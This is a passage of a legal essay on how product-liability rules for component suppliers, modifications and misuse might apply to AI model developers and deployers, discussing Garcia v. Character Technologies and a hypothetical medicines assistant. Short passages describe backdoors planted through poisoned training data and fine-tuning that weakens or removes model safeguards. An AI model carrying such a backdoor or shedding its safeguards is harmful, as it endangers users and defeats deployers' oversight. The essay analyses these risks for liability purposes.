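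In Mansfield's account, every manufacturer has two things to sell, the product and information about its risks. Consumers have trouble buying safety information separately, so the law makes manufacturers supply it with the product. This requirement works less well for the supplier of a cheap valve that fits hundreds of machines. Investigating every machine might cost far more than the valve is worth, and the supplier might have to raise the valve's price until nobody bought it. A log-splitter manufacturer needs to investigate only one use, so it can hire an expert or commission a study and recover the cost over many sales.

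The same argument explains why courts give less protection to a supplier that builds a specialised component to a customer's specifications. Such a supplier is liable for following the design only if the design is obviously dangerous. It knows what the component is for and can charge for any safety research, so Mansfield thinks it is reasonable to expect more from this supplier than from the seller of a standard valve.

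His argument is less convincing when the supplier already has the information. In one case he discusses, a worker caught her hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning chitterlings. The company that supplied the replacement chain also made such machines, and had redesigned its own to remove the hazard. A federal appeals court still held that it had no duty to warn. Mansfield defends this result by arguing that a duty to disclose existing knowledge would soon become a duty to search for it. After an accident, a plaintiff can usually find a memo or report that one of the supplier's employees had seen, so a careful supplier would have to collect and assess all such documents in advance. That concern is fair for a large company's scattered files, but it hardly applies to a company that had already redesigned its own machine.

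The rule also leaves some victims with nobody to pay them, as Vitek's bankruptcy shows. *The Buck Stops Here* answers that this risk exists in most product liability suits. That is true, but the maker's insolvency is one of the main reasons victims sue suppliers, so the rule often matters most when nobody else can pay.

### Where the cases conflict

Fischer, a law professor, sets out pairs of decisions that are hard to reconcile. The maker of a hydraulic valve was not liable for failing to choose a design that would have made a log-splitter safer, but the maker of an air valve could be liable for failing to provide installation instructions that would have made a box-stacking machine safer. DuPont did not have to warn about Teflon in medical implants, but the maker of a general-purpose electrical switch could be liable for failing to warn that metallic dust from one particular machine might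 jam it.

Fischer would normally exempt suppliers of sound components. He would make an exception only when both efficiency and fairness favour liability. For efficiency he asks who was the cheapest cost avoider, the test that Sharkey applies to software. For fairness he asks who was morally responsible for the harm. He finds four situations in which courts already impose liability and both answers point to the supplier:

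- The supplier also designed the finished product.
- The component has only one use, like the pool liner.
- The component has many uses but is dangerous in most or all of them.
- The supplier built the component to the buyer's specifications and actually knew that the design was excessively dangerous.

The air valve is one of the components that are dangerous across their uses. It could set a machine moving after someone had switched off the power, because compressed air remained in the lines. The plaintiff had evidence that one set of warnings and instructions would have worked for every buyer. The valve's maker could therefore discover and explain the danger most easily, and the maker of the box-stacking machine was best placed to act on the explanation.

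When two firms must both act, however, holding each liable for its own task can lead them to spend too much. Fischer takes an example from Richard Cunningham, who wrote about the problem as a law student. One firm can detect a danger and warn about it for $23, and a second can then correct it for $25. The expected liability is $35, so each firm spends the money to avoid it, and together they spend $48, which is $13 more than the expected liability.

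Cunningham proposes dividing the damages in proportion to the firms' prevention costs. The first firm would then face 23/48 of $35, or about $17, and would not spend $23 to avoid it. If the expected liability were $60, the firms' shares would be about $29 and $31, and both would pay for prevention. Fischer considers the formula impractical because courts would need to know each firm's costs.

For the harder cases, he prefers three factors from a 1978 decision, *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* Ford had sold a truck chassis that another firm turned into a garbage truck, and the truck, which had no backup alarm, backed into a man. The court asked at what stage the industry usually installs such a device, which firm had more expertise, and at which stage installation was most practical. It ruled for Ford because the chassis could become many kinds of truck, not all of which needed an alarm, and because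 the other firm knew more about garbage trucks. PACCAR did not get the same protection in a similar case about a reversing truck, mainly because its kit could become only one kind of vehicle.

Fischer finds substantial participation a useful test but thinks the *Verge* factors are better. He discusses a Rhode Island case in which a worker caught his arm in an unguarded pulley on a conveyor. Colmar had chosen and supplied the conveyor's parts, and a contractor had built it. The court applied section 5 and let the claim against Colmar proceed because Colmar had participated in the design. Colmar said that only the contractor could have made the guard, which had to fit the finished conveyor on site. Fischer argues that if this was true, Colmar should not be liable for the missing guard, however much it participated.

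He also expects courts to find substantial participation only rarely, because suppliers seldom get that involved. Most disputes will instead depend on whether the component itself was defective because it lacked a safety feature or a warning, and section 5 gives only limited guidance on that question. In the first of the drafters' two illustrations, the maker of a pool liner without depth markings is liable if the design is defective for every pool. In the second, a supplier of bulk foam is not liable when a customer makes it into dangerous disposable dishware, even if both firms know of the danger. The second illustration is hard to reconcile with holding a supplier liable for knowingly building to a dangerous specification. Mansfield's argument about information costs does not fully explain the difference either, since the foam supplier already has the information.

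### What a California jury hears

California judges instruct jurors on substantial participation with the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025). Under this instruction, a supplier may be liable if the plaintiff proves that the supplier "substantially participated in the integration" of the component into the end product's design, and that the end product was defective as a result. Other standard instructions explain what counts as a defect, but this one does not define substantial participation or include any of the examples from comment e. Jurors in a case like Davis's would therefore get little guidance from it on whether compatible wiring and a few technical discussions are enough.

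California courts call the rule a defence, but the plaintiff must prove that an exception applies. If the plaintiff claims that the component itself was defective, the judge gives the ordinary product liability instructions instead.

The rule also does not apply when a material hurts someone before it becomes part of anything else. Advocate Magazine's *Appellate Reports and Shorter Takes* describes a 2016 case in which a foundry worker said that fumes from molten metal and dust from moulding materials had given him a lung disease. The California Supreme Court let him sue the suppliers because he claimed that the materials themselves, not a finished product, had harmed him when used as the suppliers intended. The Judicial Council of California notes that the same court has not decided whether the rule protects only suppliers of fungible (interchangeable) goods, such as sand or screws.

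## The component supplier rule applied to models

If a court treats the model as a product, section 5 of the 1998 Restatement gives the patient in the medicines example two ways to hold the developer liable. The patient can show that a defect in the model itself caused the harm, or that the developer substantially participated in integrating the model into the assistant and that this integration made the assistant defective. Neither claim appears to have gone to trial against a model supplier, so lawyers have to reason from cases about presses, trucks and Teflon.

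### A flaw in the model or in one product

A flaw in the model itself should turn up in other products that use the same model. When the model is wrapped, an expert can check for such a flaw by putting the patient's question to both the bare model and the assistant. Each must be asked many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the bare model gives a dangerous dose 30 times in 1,000 and the assistant 32 times, the deployer's additions have changed almost nothing and the fault is probably in the weights. If the bare model does so twice and the assistant 200 times, the likely cause is something the deployer added, perhaps an instruction always to give a definite number.

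If the fault is in the weights, the patient still has to show that the design was unreasonably risky to hold the developer liable, because a product can be dangerous without being defective. The developer may still be liable when the fault is in the deployer's instructions. If an instruction that many deployers would naturally write makes the model invent doses, the patient can argue that the model is unfit for a use the developer should have expected.

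Some failures come from the way a model interacts with the rest of the deployer's product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) uses the term "cascade" for interactions along the AI supply chain whose effects accumulate downstream, and criticises evaluations that test the model and other components separately. In the medicines assistant, the model might usually be right but sound equally confident when it is wrong. The deployer might prompt it to give short answers, which removes its usual advice to check with a pharmacist, so the patient sees only a number. Either choice might be defensible alone. Under section 5 this looks like a sound component in a defective product, so the deployer is liable and the developer is not, unless the developer took part in the integration. This result is harsh for a deployer that could not have learned from the developer's tests how the two choices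 would interact.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware up to the records of what the system did, and would hold whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. A deployer would not be responsible for layers it can't control just because it was named the system's owner. This approach works well when one layer has clearly failed, but less well when a failure cascades through several layers.

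### Flaws fixed in pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict missing words in an enormous body of text. Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem* argues that developers should be liable for flaws from this stage because nobody downstream can repair them. Pretraining typically starts with Common Crawl, a free archive of about four billion web pages. The model absorbs the archive's medical misinformation, stereotypes and mistakes along with everything else. A firm that fine-tunes the model later can adjust its behaviour a little but cannot rebuild what the model learned.

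The post calls these flaws structural defects. It would hold deployers and fine-tuners liable for what it calls instructional defects, which come from fine-tuning, prompts or an unsuitable use.

The argument is most convincing for backdoors. An attacker who adds a few poisoned examples to the training data can make the model misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears in its input. Standard evaluations do not detect this, so a deployer is unlikely to find it. The post treats a backdoor as a manufacturing defect. Ramakrishnan doubts that model flaws usually fit that category, but his doubt is less persuasive when an outsider planted the flaw.

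A wrong dose is different because the deployer can stop it from reaching a patient, even though it cannot correct what the model learned about the medicine. It can check each number against a table of safe doses or refuse dosing questions. So a flaw the deployer cannot repair may still be easy to contain, provided the deployer knows about it. The post suggests that, before licensing a model, the developer should record which biases it looked for, which tests it ran for memorised private data and what it fixed. The deployer could use a similar record of the model's accuracy on medical questions to decide where to put its own checks.

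Stanford Law School's post also proposes a safe harbour. A developer that followed a published set of data-handling controls would be presumed not negligent over structural defects. A plaintiff could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a specific risk and failed to apply the control meant for it. The safe harbour fits badly with section 5. Strict liability for a manufacturing defect doesn't depend on negligence, so a developer could qualify for the safe harbour and still owe damages for a backdoor.

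The post extends its argument to models that learn from video how objects move. A robot trained on such a model might misjudge how easily glass breaks or how much distance a vehicle needs to stop. The post calls this a design defect and says the reasonable alternative is a model whose developer tested how accurately it predicts physical behavior before licensing it. But testing only finds the flaw, so the plaintiff would probably also have to show that the developer could have fixed it.

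### What would a safer model look like?

For the medicines assistant, the plaintiff could propose alternative designs in which the developer used better medical text in training, taught the model to refuse dosing questions, or screened its answers before they left the developer's servers. Some of these would hurt other customers. For example, a model that refuses all dosing questions would be useless to the hospital pharmacists in version (d). DuPont won on a similar point in the jaw-implant cases, where the court reasoned that redesigned Teflon would no longer have been Teflon.

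But a model is easier to vary than a resin. A developer can set the same model to refuse dosing questions for one customer and answer them for another. It could refuse by default and unlock the answers for deployers that show how they check them, which would preserve most of the model's usefulness. This alternative is also easier to prove than a claim about training data, since an expert can test a refusal setting in an afternoon but can't retrain a foundation model to show that other data would have produced better answers.

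The outcome may depend on which benefits the jury counts. If it counts every use of the model, from translation to programming, almost any single flaw looks small. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to other kinds of liability for foundation models partly because negligence is more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. But when a narrow fix exists, the jury should weigh the harm it would have prevented against the burden it would have imposed, including on other customers, rather than consider the model's total value.

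### Raw material or single-use part?

Courts give more protection to suppliers of components with many uses, and foundation models have far more uses than most components. Ramakrishnan calls these models "polymathic" because they work across commercial, social, military and political domains. A developer would therefore compare itself to DuPont, the supplier of Teflon.

A foundation model developer only partly meets the conditions that Mansfield sets for protecting a supplier. The developer did not design a general-purpose model for one kind of product, and the deployer has usually done at least some of the adapting. The parties would dispute whether the model is generally safe as a building block. The developer's biggest difficulty is that Mansfield protects suppliers when the danger comes from a customer's specialised use. Teflon became dangerous when Vitek put it under load in a jaw joint,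 far from its ordinary use. Most buyers want a language model to answer questions, so a harmful answer comes from the model's ordinary use.

Mansfield's economic argument is also weaker for models. The maker of a cheap valve would have to investigate each machine separately, whereas a developer can test its model on medical questions once and spread the cost over every deployer in medicine. His argument is stronger for unusual uses, such as scheduling repairs for one type of lift, because the developer would have to learn the customer's business to know what harm a wrong answer could cause.

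The single-use rule from *Brewer v. PACCAR* does not fit an ordinary foundation model either, because the right safety features depend on what the deployer builds. A dosing check would be pointless in a program for writing novels. A plaintiff could describe the model's use more broadly, as producing text that people rely on, but that description doesn't identify a particular safety feature. The use of the glider kit in *Brewer* did identify one, because every truck reverses. A model that the developer sells specifically for health questions, or tunes for one customer, is much closer to the glider kit.

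### Safety filters that a deployer can switch off

Suppose the developer of such a health model supplies a filter that blocks any answer containing a dose outside the normal range, and lets deployers switch it off. The filter resembles the backup alarm in *Brewer*, which PACCAR fitted only when a customer requested it. Under the Indiana rule, the developer would have no duty to make the filter permanent if it offered the filter and the deployer declined it.

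PACCAR had no document to prove its offer. A developer that runs its own servers can easily keep better records. The best evidence would be a log showing that the filter was available for this version of the model and who switched it off and when, together with a copy of the explanation that person saw. A sentence in the developer's documentation would be much weaker, since the deployer could deny having read it.

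Switching off a filter that is on by default is a clear refusal, but a deployer may never have noticed a filter that is off by default. The filter must also be the feature the plaintiff says was missing. A deployer that switched off a filter for violent language has not refused one that would have caught a wrong dose. If the dosing filter was on but failed, the developer cannot use the defence that the deployer refused it.

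A developer can also avoid the duty by proving that the finished product is safe without the filter. In version (d), the developer would point to the pharmacist who checks each answer. PACCAR made a similar argument about a spotter but lost it for lack of proof, so the developer would need evidence of how often pharmacists catch this kind of error.

Proof is harder with open weights because the developer has no log of what happens after the download. The developer could publish the filter alongside the weights and make users accept terms that describe it. That would prove that the developer offered the filter, but it would not show whether the deployer refused it or just never installed it.

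### Garcia's claim against Google

The main ruling on a company's participation in someone else's AI product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a teenage boy who used Character A.I. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let his mother, Megan Garcia, proceed with her claim that Google was liable as a component maker.

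According to the complaint, the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They started work on their own company before leaving that November. Garcia alleged that the model underlying the app "was invented and initially built at Google." In May 2023 Google began providing the company with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in exchange for a note convertible into shares. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

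Google argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in the app, or any substantial participation by Google in integrating one. Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had already made public. She cited an earlier case in which a drug company did not become a component supplier just because the maker of a generic version copied its label. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and Conway accepted this as an allegation that Google had supplied a component.

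Conway relied on Google's cloud services for the participation requirement. Garcia had alleged that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product," and Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim. She also accepted the allegation that the app was defective because it integrated a model with humanlike mannerisms, and that this caused the death.

Conway's reasoning about the cloud services is weak. The app could not run without electricity either, but a power company does not help to design it. She contrasted Google with a supplier that had designed car seats with Saturn. An earlier court had held that this joint design work was not enough for substantial participation, yet it seems much closer to the examples in comment e than supplying computing power does.

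The order contains a better argument in its discussion of the separate claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, where Conway noted that Google had tailored its services to the company's specific needs. Tailoring is at least some kind of design work, although tailoring servers is different from tailoring a chatbot. The aiding claim also requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, which Conway inferred from alleged internal Google research on the dangers of its models. According to Eric Goldman's blog, Google or Character Technologies might have fixed those problems after 2021, but the court could not consider evidence of this so early in the case.

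Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, but Google denied them. A spokesperson said Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

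The parties announced a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, so the evidence never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. Dawn reported that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas and that the parties did not disclose the terms.

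No court appears to have decided since then whether a model supplier is a component maker. Most of the later chatbot suits concern developers' own apps. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI argued in three suits over a shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. Even a clear ruling in those suits would do little to clarify suppliers' liability, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app.

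### Is every model supplier now liable?

Goldman, who says he is no expert in product liability, reads the *Garcia* order as suggesting that any company offering a model for use in other firms' products could be strictly liable for any harm those products cause. He expects developers would then use their models only in their own apps, leaving even fewer companies in control of the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* also reads the order broadly and warns cloud providers and hardware suppliers as well as model developers.

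Section 5 does not go that far. A developer that sells the same model to everyone on standard terms has done none of the things comment e gives as examples of substantial participation: it has not designed the model to work specifically in the medicines assistant, helped to modify the assistant or played a substantial role in choosing the model for it. The law firm Hodgson Russ observes that companies selling off-the-shelf components often avoid liability if they stay out of the end product's design. If the model is sound, its developer should be able to use the same defence. If the model itself is defective, the developer can be liable without any participation, as component makers always could be.

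Goldman's fear is more realistic if other courts copy Conway's treatment of cloud hosting. A developer that sells access through an API usually also provides the computing power, and the deployer's product can't work without it. If that counted as substantial participation, the developer would be participating in every product built on its hosted model, while a developer that only published its weights would not. That reading would make comment e nearly meaningless for hosted models. The order is only one trial court's ruling on a complaint, so other courts are free to reject it. But even a supplier that expects to win may face years of litigation first, as DuPont did.

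### Between selling access and building the product

Many developers do more than sell access. Sayidali suggests in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that exclusive partnerships, joint design and custom software for connecting a model to a product could all support a claim against the supplier. Exclusivity seems the weakest basis for a claim, because a company can be a product's only supplier without knowing much about its design.

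Shared engineers are stronger evidence that the developer helped design the product. If the developer's staff write the assistant's prompt, choose its tools and decide how it handles dosing questions, they are helping to design it. If they only explain an error message or the maximum length of a prompt, they are giving technical advice. Many cases will fall in between, and compatible wiring and some discussions before installation were enough to send the claim against Komatsu back towards a jury. A developer's support messages could therefore be important evidence.

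With custom training, whether the developer substantially participated in the product's design depends mainly on who worked out what the model should do. A deployer that uploads its own examples to an automated service has in effect written a specification, and comment e does not count building to a specification as substantial participation. A developer whose researchers study the deployer's patients, write the examples and adjust the model until it works in the assistant is designing a part for that product.

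Reviewing the deployer's design is harder to classify. A developer adds nothing to the design if it reads a description of the assistant and raises no objection, but it does contribute if it insists on a different interface before launch. Sayidali advises suppliers to consider requiring safety tests or content filters before their models go into consumer products. A developer can probably do this with little legal risk if it imposes the same conditions on everyone. The risk grows when it negotiates safeguards for one product, though its help may be most valuable then.

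A developer's approval of a product raises a similar problem. A California suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself alleges that Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder, approved an unsafe update of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son*). If a court accepts that theory, developers that approve individual launches will have reason to worry about liability. Permission for a whole category of use, such as health information, is weaker evidence of involvement, since the developer may never have seen the product.

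A developer may have clearly participated in the integration but had nothing to do with the particular flaw. For example, its engineers might have helped the assistant read patients' records while the deployer alone wrote the dosing instructions. Section 5 requires that the integration made the product defective, but it doesn't clearly require that the supplier's own contribution did. Fischer objected to the Rhode Island conveyor ruling for this reason, and his objection applies equally here. A court could avoid the problem by asking whether the developer took part in the decision that made the assistant dangerous.

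### The value chain factors

Beatriz Botero Arcila (2025), a law professor at Sciences Po, uses the component and raw material cases to develop a broader test in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*. She divides the life of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and notes that different firms may handle each stage or supply inputs such as labelled data. She would have courts consider:

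- the relative expertise of the firms involved
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the deployer uses the system
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use and its risks
- how far each firm participated in the outcome that caused the harm.

Her first two factors resemble the ones Fischer took from *Verge v. Ford*. The foreseeability factor is a bigger change, because the court in the jaw-implant cases rejected it as too great a burden on suppliers. The burden is smaller when the use is as obvious as medical advice. Stanford Law School's post argues that even a developer training a model in 2024 would have known that people would ask it medical, legal and financial questions.

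For the medicines assistant, the factors point in different directions. The developer knows more about how the model fails, and the deployer should know more about medicines and how patients will use the answers. A table of safe doses is probably easiest to add at implementation, which favours the developer. Precautions are more important because patients act on the answers without a professional's help, but this doesn't settle who should take them. Botero Arcila's factors would therefore give a court good reasons for dividing responsibility, but the result would still be hard to predict. They may be more useful for deciding each firm's share of the damages than for deciding whether a developer is liable at all.

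In a related report that Mozilla (2025) commissioned, she proposes that firms along the chain share liability when a plaintiff can show fault, and that plaintiffs get easier access to evidence and a lighter or shifted burden of proof. She would keep stricter liability for some cases. The changes to evidence and proof would help a patient who can't see the developer's training records, a problem that section 5 does not solve.

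### The wrapped and fine-tuned assistants

In version (a), the deployer wraps a standard model. The patient has little evidence of participation unless the court follows *Garcia* on hosting or the developer's engineers helped build the assistant, so the claim against the developer would depend on a defect in the model. The patient's expert would have to show that the bare model makes the same error and that a feasible change, such as refusing dosing questions by default, would have prevented it. The developer would reply that a general-purpose model needs different safeguards in different products and that the deployer was better placed to add a dosing check. The developer would probably win on participation, but the defect question could well go to a jury. If the patient proved that the model was defective and caused the injury, both firms would be liable, because a deployer is also responsible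 for defects in the parts it uses.

In version (b), the deployer has fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers. The patient can now argue that the component is the tuned model, which has only one foreseeable use. That makes *Brewer* relevant. The patient could say that the developer should have built in a dosing filter, and the developer would need to prove that it offered one or that the assistant was safe without it. General advice to customers to test their own models would not prove that the developer offered a filter. Its safety tests don't help much either, because they did not cover doses.

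The developer has a good defense if the error came from the deployer's examples. If only the tuned model gives the wrong dose, and the deployer's examples contain the same mistake, the developer resembles a manufacturer that followed a customer's specification. Courts usually hold such a manufacturer liable only if the design was obviously dangerous or the manufacturer actually knew of the danger. Storing the uploaded examples on its servers does not by itself show that the developer knew what they contained. A patient would have a much stronger case with proof that an employee noticed the wrong doses, or an automated check flagged them, before the developer released the tuned model.

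If the base model makes the same error, the flaw probably predates the fine-tuning, and the specification defence no longer helps the developer. The patient would then have the same claim about the underlying model as in version (a), and could add that the developer knew from the uploaded examples, or could easily have found out, that this customer would give its model's answers to patients.

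## Changes made after the model is supplied

A developer can also argue that a change made after it supplied the model caused the injury. The deployer may have written new instructions, connected a tool, retrained the weights or removed a safeguard. American courts have three overlapping doctrines for this argument: substantial modification, misuse and superseding cause. They differ most in how they treat changes that the original maker could have foreseen. That difference matters a great deal for foundation models, because developers expect other firms to adapt them.

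### The hole in the safety gate

In 1965 Reed-Prentice sold a plastic moulding machine with a safety gate that kept hands away from the mould. According to PastPaperHero's summary of Gerald Robinson's case, Plastic Jewel Parts later cut a 6-by-14-inch hole in the gate to feed a nylon cord through continuously. Robinson, a 17-year-old who worked on the machine at Plastic Jewel, was injured when he reached through the hole in October 1971, and he sued.

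In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer is not liable if someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the manufacturer's "possession and control" and the alteration is the proximate cause of the injury. The rule covers both strict liability and negligence, and it applies even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. A dissenting judge objected that Reed-Prentice had "the strongest reason to know of its customer's intended misuse."

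New York courts have also applied the rule to component makers, whose position is closer to a model developer's. In the Appellate Division's *Frey v Rockford Safety Equipment Co*, an employer fitted a switch that let a punch press run without its barrier, and a worker was hurt. She sued the makers of two safety components in the press. Neither had known about the switch, and both won without a trial.

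The rule does not protect a manufacturer that purposely built the product to permit or encourage use without the safety feature, as the New York Appellate Division noted in a case from the Bronx. A claim for failure to warn can also survive a substantial modification, and a design claim may survive if the safety feature itself was the problem. In a 2014 case before the New York Court of Appeals, the rotating driveline of a post hole digger caught Jessica Bowers and dragged her in. The digger's owner had removed its plastic safety shield after years of use had damaged it beyond repair. The defendants asked the court to dismiss her design claims because of the removal. The court refused, over a dissent, because there was evidence that a defect in the shield had led the owner to remove it, according to New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary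 Judgment*.

To end the case before trial, a manufacturer has to show that the modification defeats the claim. At trial, the plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer.

### Misuse and superseding cause

Foreseeability matters much more in California. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the plaintiff first produces evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The defendant must then prove that misuse caused the injury. Misuse is a complete defence only if unforeseeable abuse or alteration after the product left the manufacturer was the sole cause of the injury. If a later change was one of several substantial causes, the jury can still consider it when comparing the parties' fault.

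Under this test, Reed-Prentice would not have had a complete defence if the dissent was right about what the company knew, because the hole in the safety gate would have been a foreseeable alteration.

Other states may assign the burden of proof differently. *The Burden of Proving Misuse in Products Liability Cases*, a 1991 article on Colorado law, explains that misuse there concerns causation, not fault. At the time, Colorado had not settled whether the defendant had to prove misuse or the plaintiff had to disprove it.

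A superseding cause is a later act so extraordinary that the law stops holding the first party responsible. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove four things:

- The other party acted after the defendant did.
- A reasonable person would consider that act a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.
- The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the other party would act negligently or wrongfully.
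- The resulting harm was of a different kind from the harm that the defendant's own conduct could have been expected to cause.

CLM's *California Product Liability Resources* suggests adapting the instruction, which is written for third-party misconduct generally, to cases involving modified products. It also says that a California appeals court treated "sole cause" and "superseding cause" as separate standards in *Perez v. VAS* (2010).

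The punch press in *Frey* shows how hard the four conditions are to meet. The employer acted after the component makers did, and the makers did not know about the switch. But bypassing a barrier to keep a press running is hardly extraordinary for an employer, and a crushed hand is the harm a barrier is meant to prevent. The makers would probably fail to prove a superseding cause in California, though they could still win if the worker could not show that their components were defective.

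### Prompts, tools and training

A deployer that writes a system prompt is using the model as the developer intended, so the developer will struggle to argue that the prompt is a substantial modification. A prompt could be a superseding cause if it was bizarre enough, such as one instructing the assistant to invent a drug dose whenever it was unsure. But any developer should expect a prompt that merely asks for short, confident answers.

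Connecting a tool to a model can change the result completely without altering the model. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee telling a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service wrongly classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, the model writes a response to a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. The model's developer has a good defence here, which is that the model was sound and another component failed, and doesn't need to argue that anyone modified the model.

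Fine-tuning resembles physically altering a product, because it changes the model's weights. But most fine-tuning is a normal use of a foundation model, so a court should ask whether the particular training created the danger or disabled a safeguard that would have prevented it.

Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The patient's lawyer could compare such a safeguard to the shield on the post hole digger and argue that it may have been badly designed if it fails under the ordinary use that the developer invites. Deliberate removal looks more like the hole in Robinson's gate, which gives the developer a stronger defence. Even then, if a dosing filter blocked so many legitimate questions that hospitals routinely removed it, a plaintiff could argue that the filter was defective.

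### When the developer sells or expects the change

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service will struggle to argue that the fine-tuning was someone else's modification. *Robinson* protects a manufacturer from liability for changes made after the product leaves its possession and control, and a model on the developer's servers remains in the developer's possession and control. In the Bronx case, the New York Appellate Division refused to decide the dispute without a trial partly because it was unclear whether the manufacturer had "performed or authorized" the alteration. A developer that runs the training has performed the alteration, even though the deployer chose the examples.

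The superseding cause defence has a similar problem, because the developer cannot say it had no reason to expect a change it was selling. It could still argue that this deployer's conduct was extraordinary. That argument might work if the deployer lied about the purpose of the training or hid dangerous examples among harmless ones, but it would be weak if the deployer made an ordinary mistake in its medical data. The developer may also have been negligent. Ramakrishnan gives inadequate monitoring of customers' fine-tuning as an example of carelessness unrelated to the model's design.

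A developer that publishes its weights has given up possession and control, so it fits *Robinson* much better. In New York, it could argue that it is not responsible for a fine-tuned copy even though it expected people to make them. In California, that expectation would undermine the defence, since adapting the model is one of the main reasons to download it. A licence that forbids certain changes would help the developer show that it did not authorise them, but would also suggest that it had foreseen them.

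Ramakrishnan argues against holding the original developer strictly liable for every later change. In his example, a developer gives a university its model weights to build a diagnostic tool for rare diseases. The university fine-tunes the model negligently, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may rightly be held liable, but doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. If developers were liable in such cases, they might stop supplying models for valuable work. A general-purpose model can also be changed in so many ways that the developer can neither foresee nor easily insure against them all.

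He also rejects the opposite view, held by some in the industry, that the developer should never be liable for a foreseeable misuse or modification. In negligence law, a party can still be liable for harm that follows someone else's wrongful act if the risk of that act is what made the party's own conduct careless. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, recognised that someone who possesses anthrax must guard against theft and criminal misuse. Courts do not, however, require car dealers to check whether their customers have valid licences. An ordinary open-weight model seems closer to the car, but a model that could help someone cause mass casualties might be closer to the anthrax.

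For open models, then, the best question is whether publishing the model with its safeguards was reasonable, given the changes people were likely to make. Ramakrishnan notes that the developer may not learn until after release what others can get the model to do. But publication lets independent researchers study the weights, which can improve safety. A court assessing reasonable care would have to consider both.

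### What a fine-tuned model inherits

The developer's argument holds only if the deployer's training replaced whatever the developer had put into the model. Hopkins and colleagues tested how much the choices made in building a base model still affect it after fine-tuning.

The researchers used Waterbirds, a collection of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the type of bird. Since most water birds appear over water, a model can learn to rely on the background, which the researchers treated as a sensitive characteristic, like a person's race or sex. They trained base models with a penalty for unfair differences between backgrounds, then fine-tuned them with another such penalty. They used three definitions of fairness and varied the strength of each penalty from 0 to 25.6. They trained more than 10,000 models, all using ResNet18,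 a relatively small image-recognition design.

The stronger the penalty on the base model, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could achieve. This trade-off also depended more on the fairness definition chosen for the base model than on the one chosen during fine-tuning. A separate mathematical analysis of a simplified model showed that a fine-tuner can reverse a constraint built into the base model, but that doing so makes the fine-tuner's other goals harder to meet.

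This is good evidence that the base model affects the result of fine-tuning. Testing the finished model for one property can miss that influence, because the drawback may appear in another property. A deployer could use the study to argue that a fault in its medicines assistant came partly from the developer's choices. But the study does not show how much a large language model retains after medical fine-tuning, and a limitation inherited from the developer is not necessarily a defect. The researchers stress that they are not arguing against fairness constraints.

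### What each firm can prevent

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI list measures that regulators could require of each firm. The list could also help a court decide what reasonable care would have involved.

| Stage | Developer | Deployer that fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Test the effects of likely changes, leave a safety margin for them, vet customers and publish the model's limits | Choose a well-documented model and follow the developer's conditions |
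| During the change | Monitor training on its own servers and restrict risky changes | Keep dangerous material out of the training data |
| After the change | Warn the deployer or cut off access if the risk seems to have grown | Test the changed model, replace weakened safeguards, update the documentation and report incidents |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many of its measures become impractical. It can still test likely changes before release, provide information and set licence terms.

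Williams and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to predict every risky modification, while a deployer may not know enough about the original model to notice that its changes have weakened a safeguard. They suggest that the deployer may find the risks easier to foresee when it adapts the model to one field. The deployer of the medicines assistant, for example, knows that patients will act on the doses. A developer with thousands of customers may not know that a particular customer's product is used this way.

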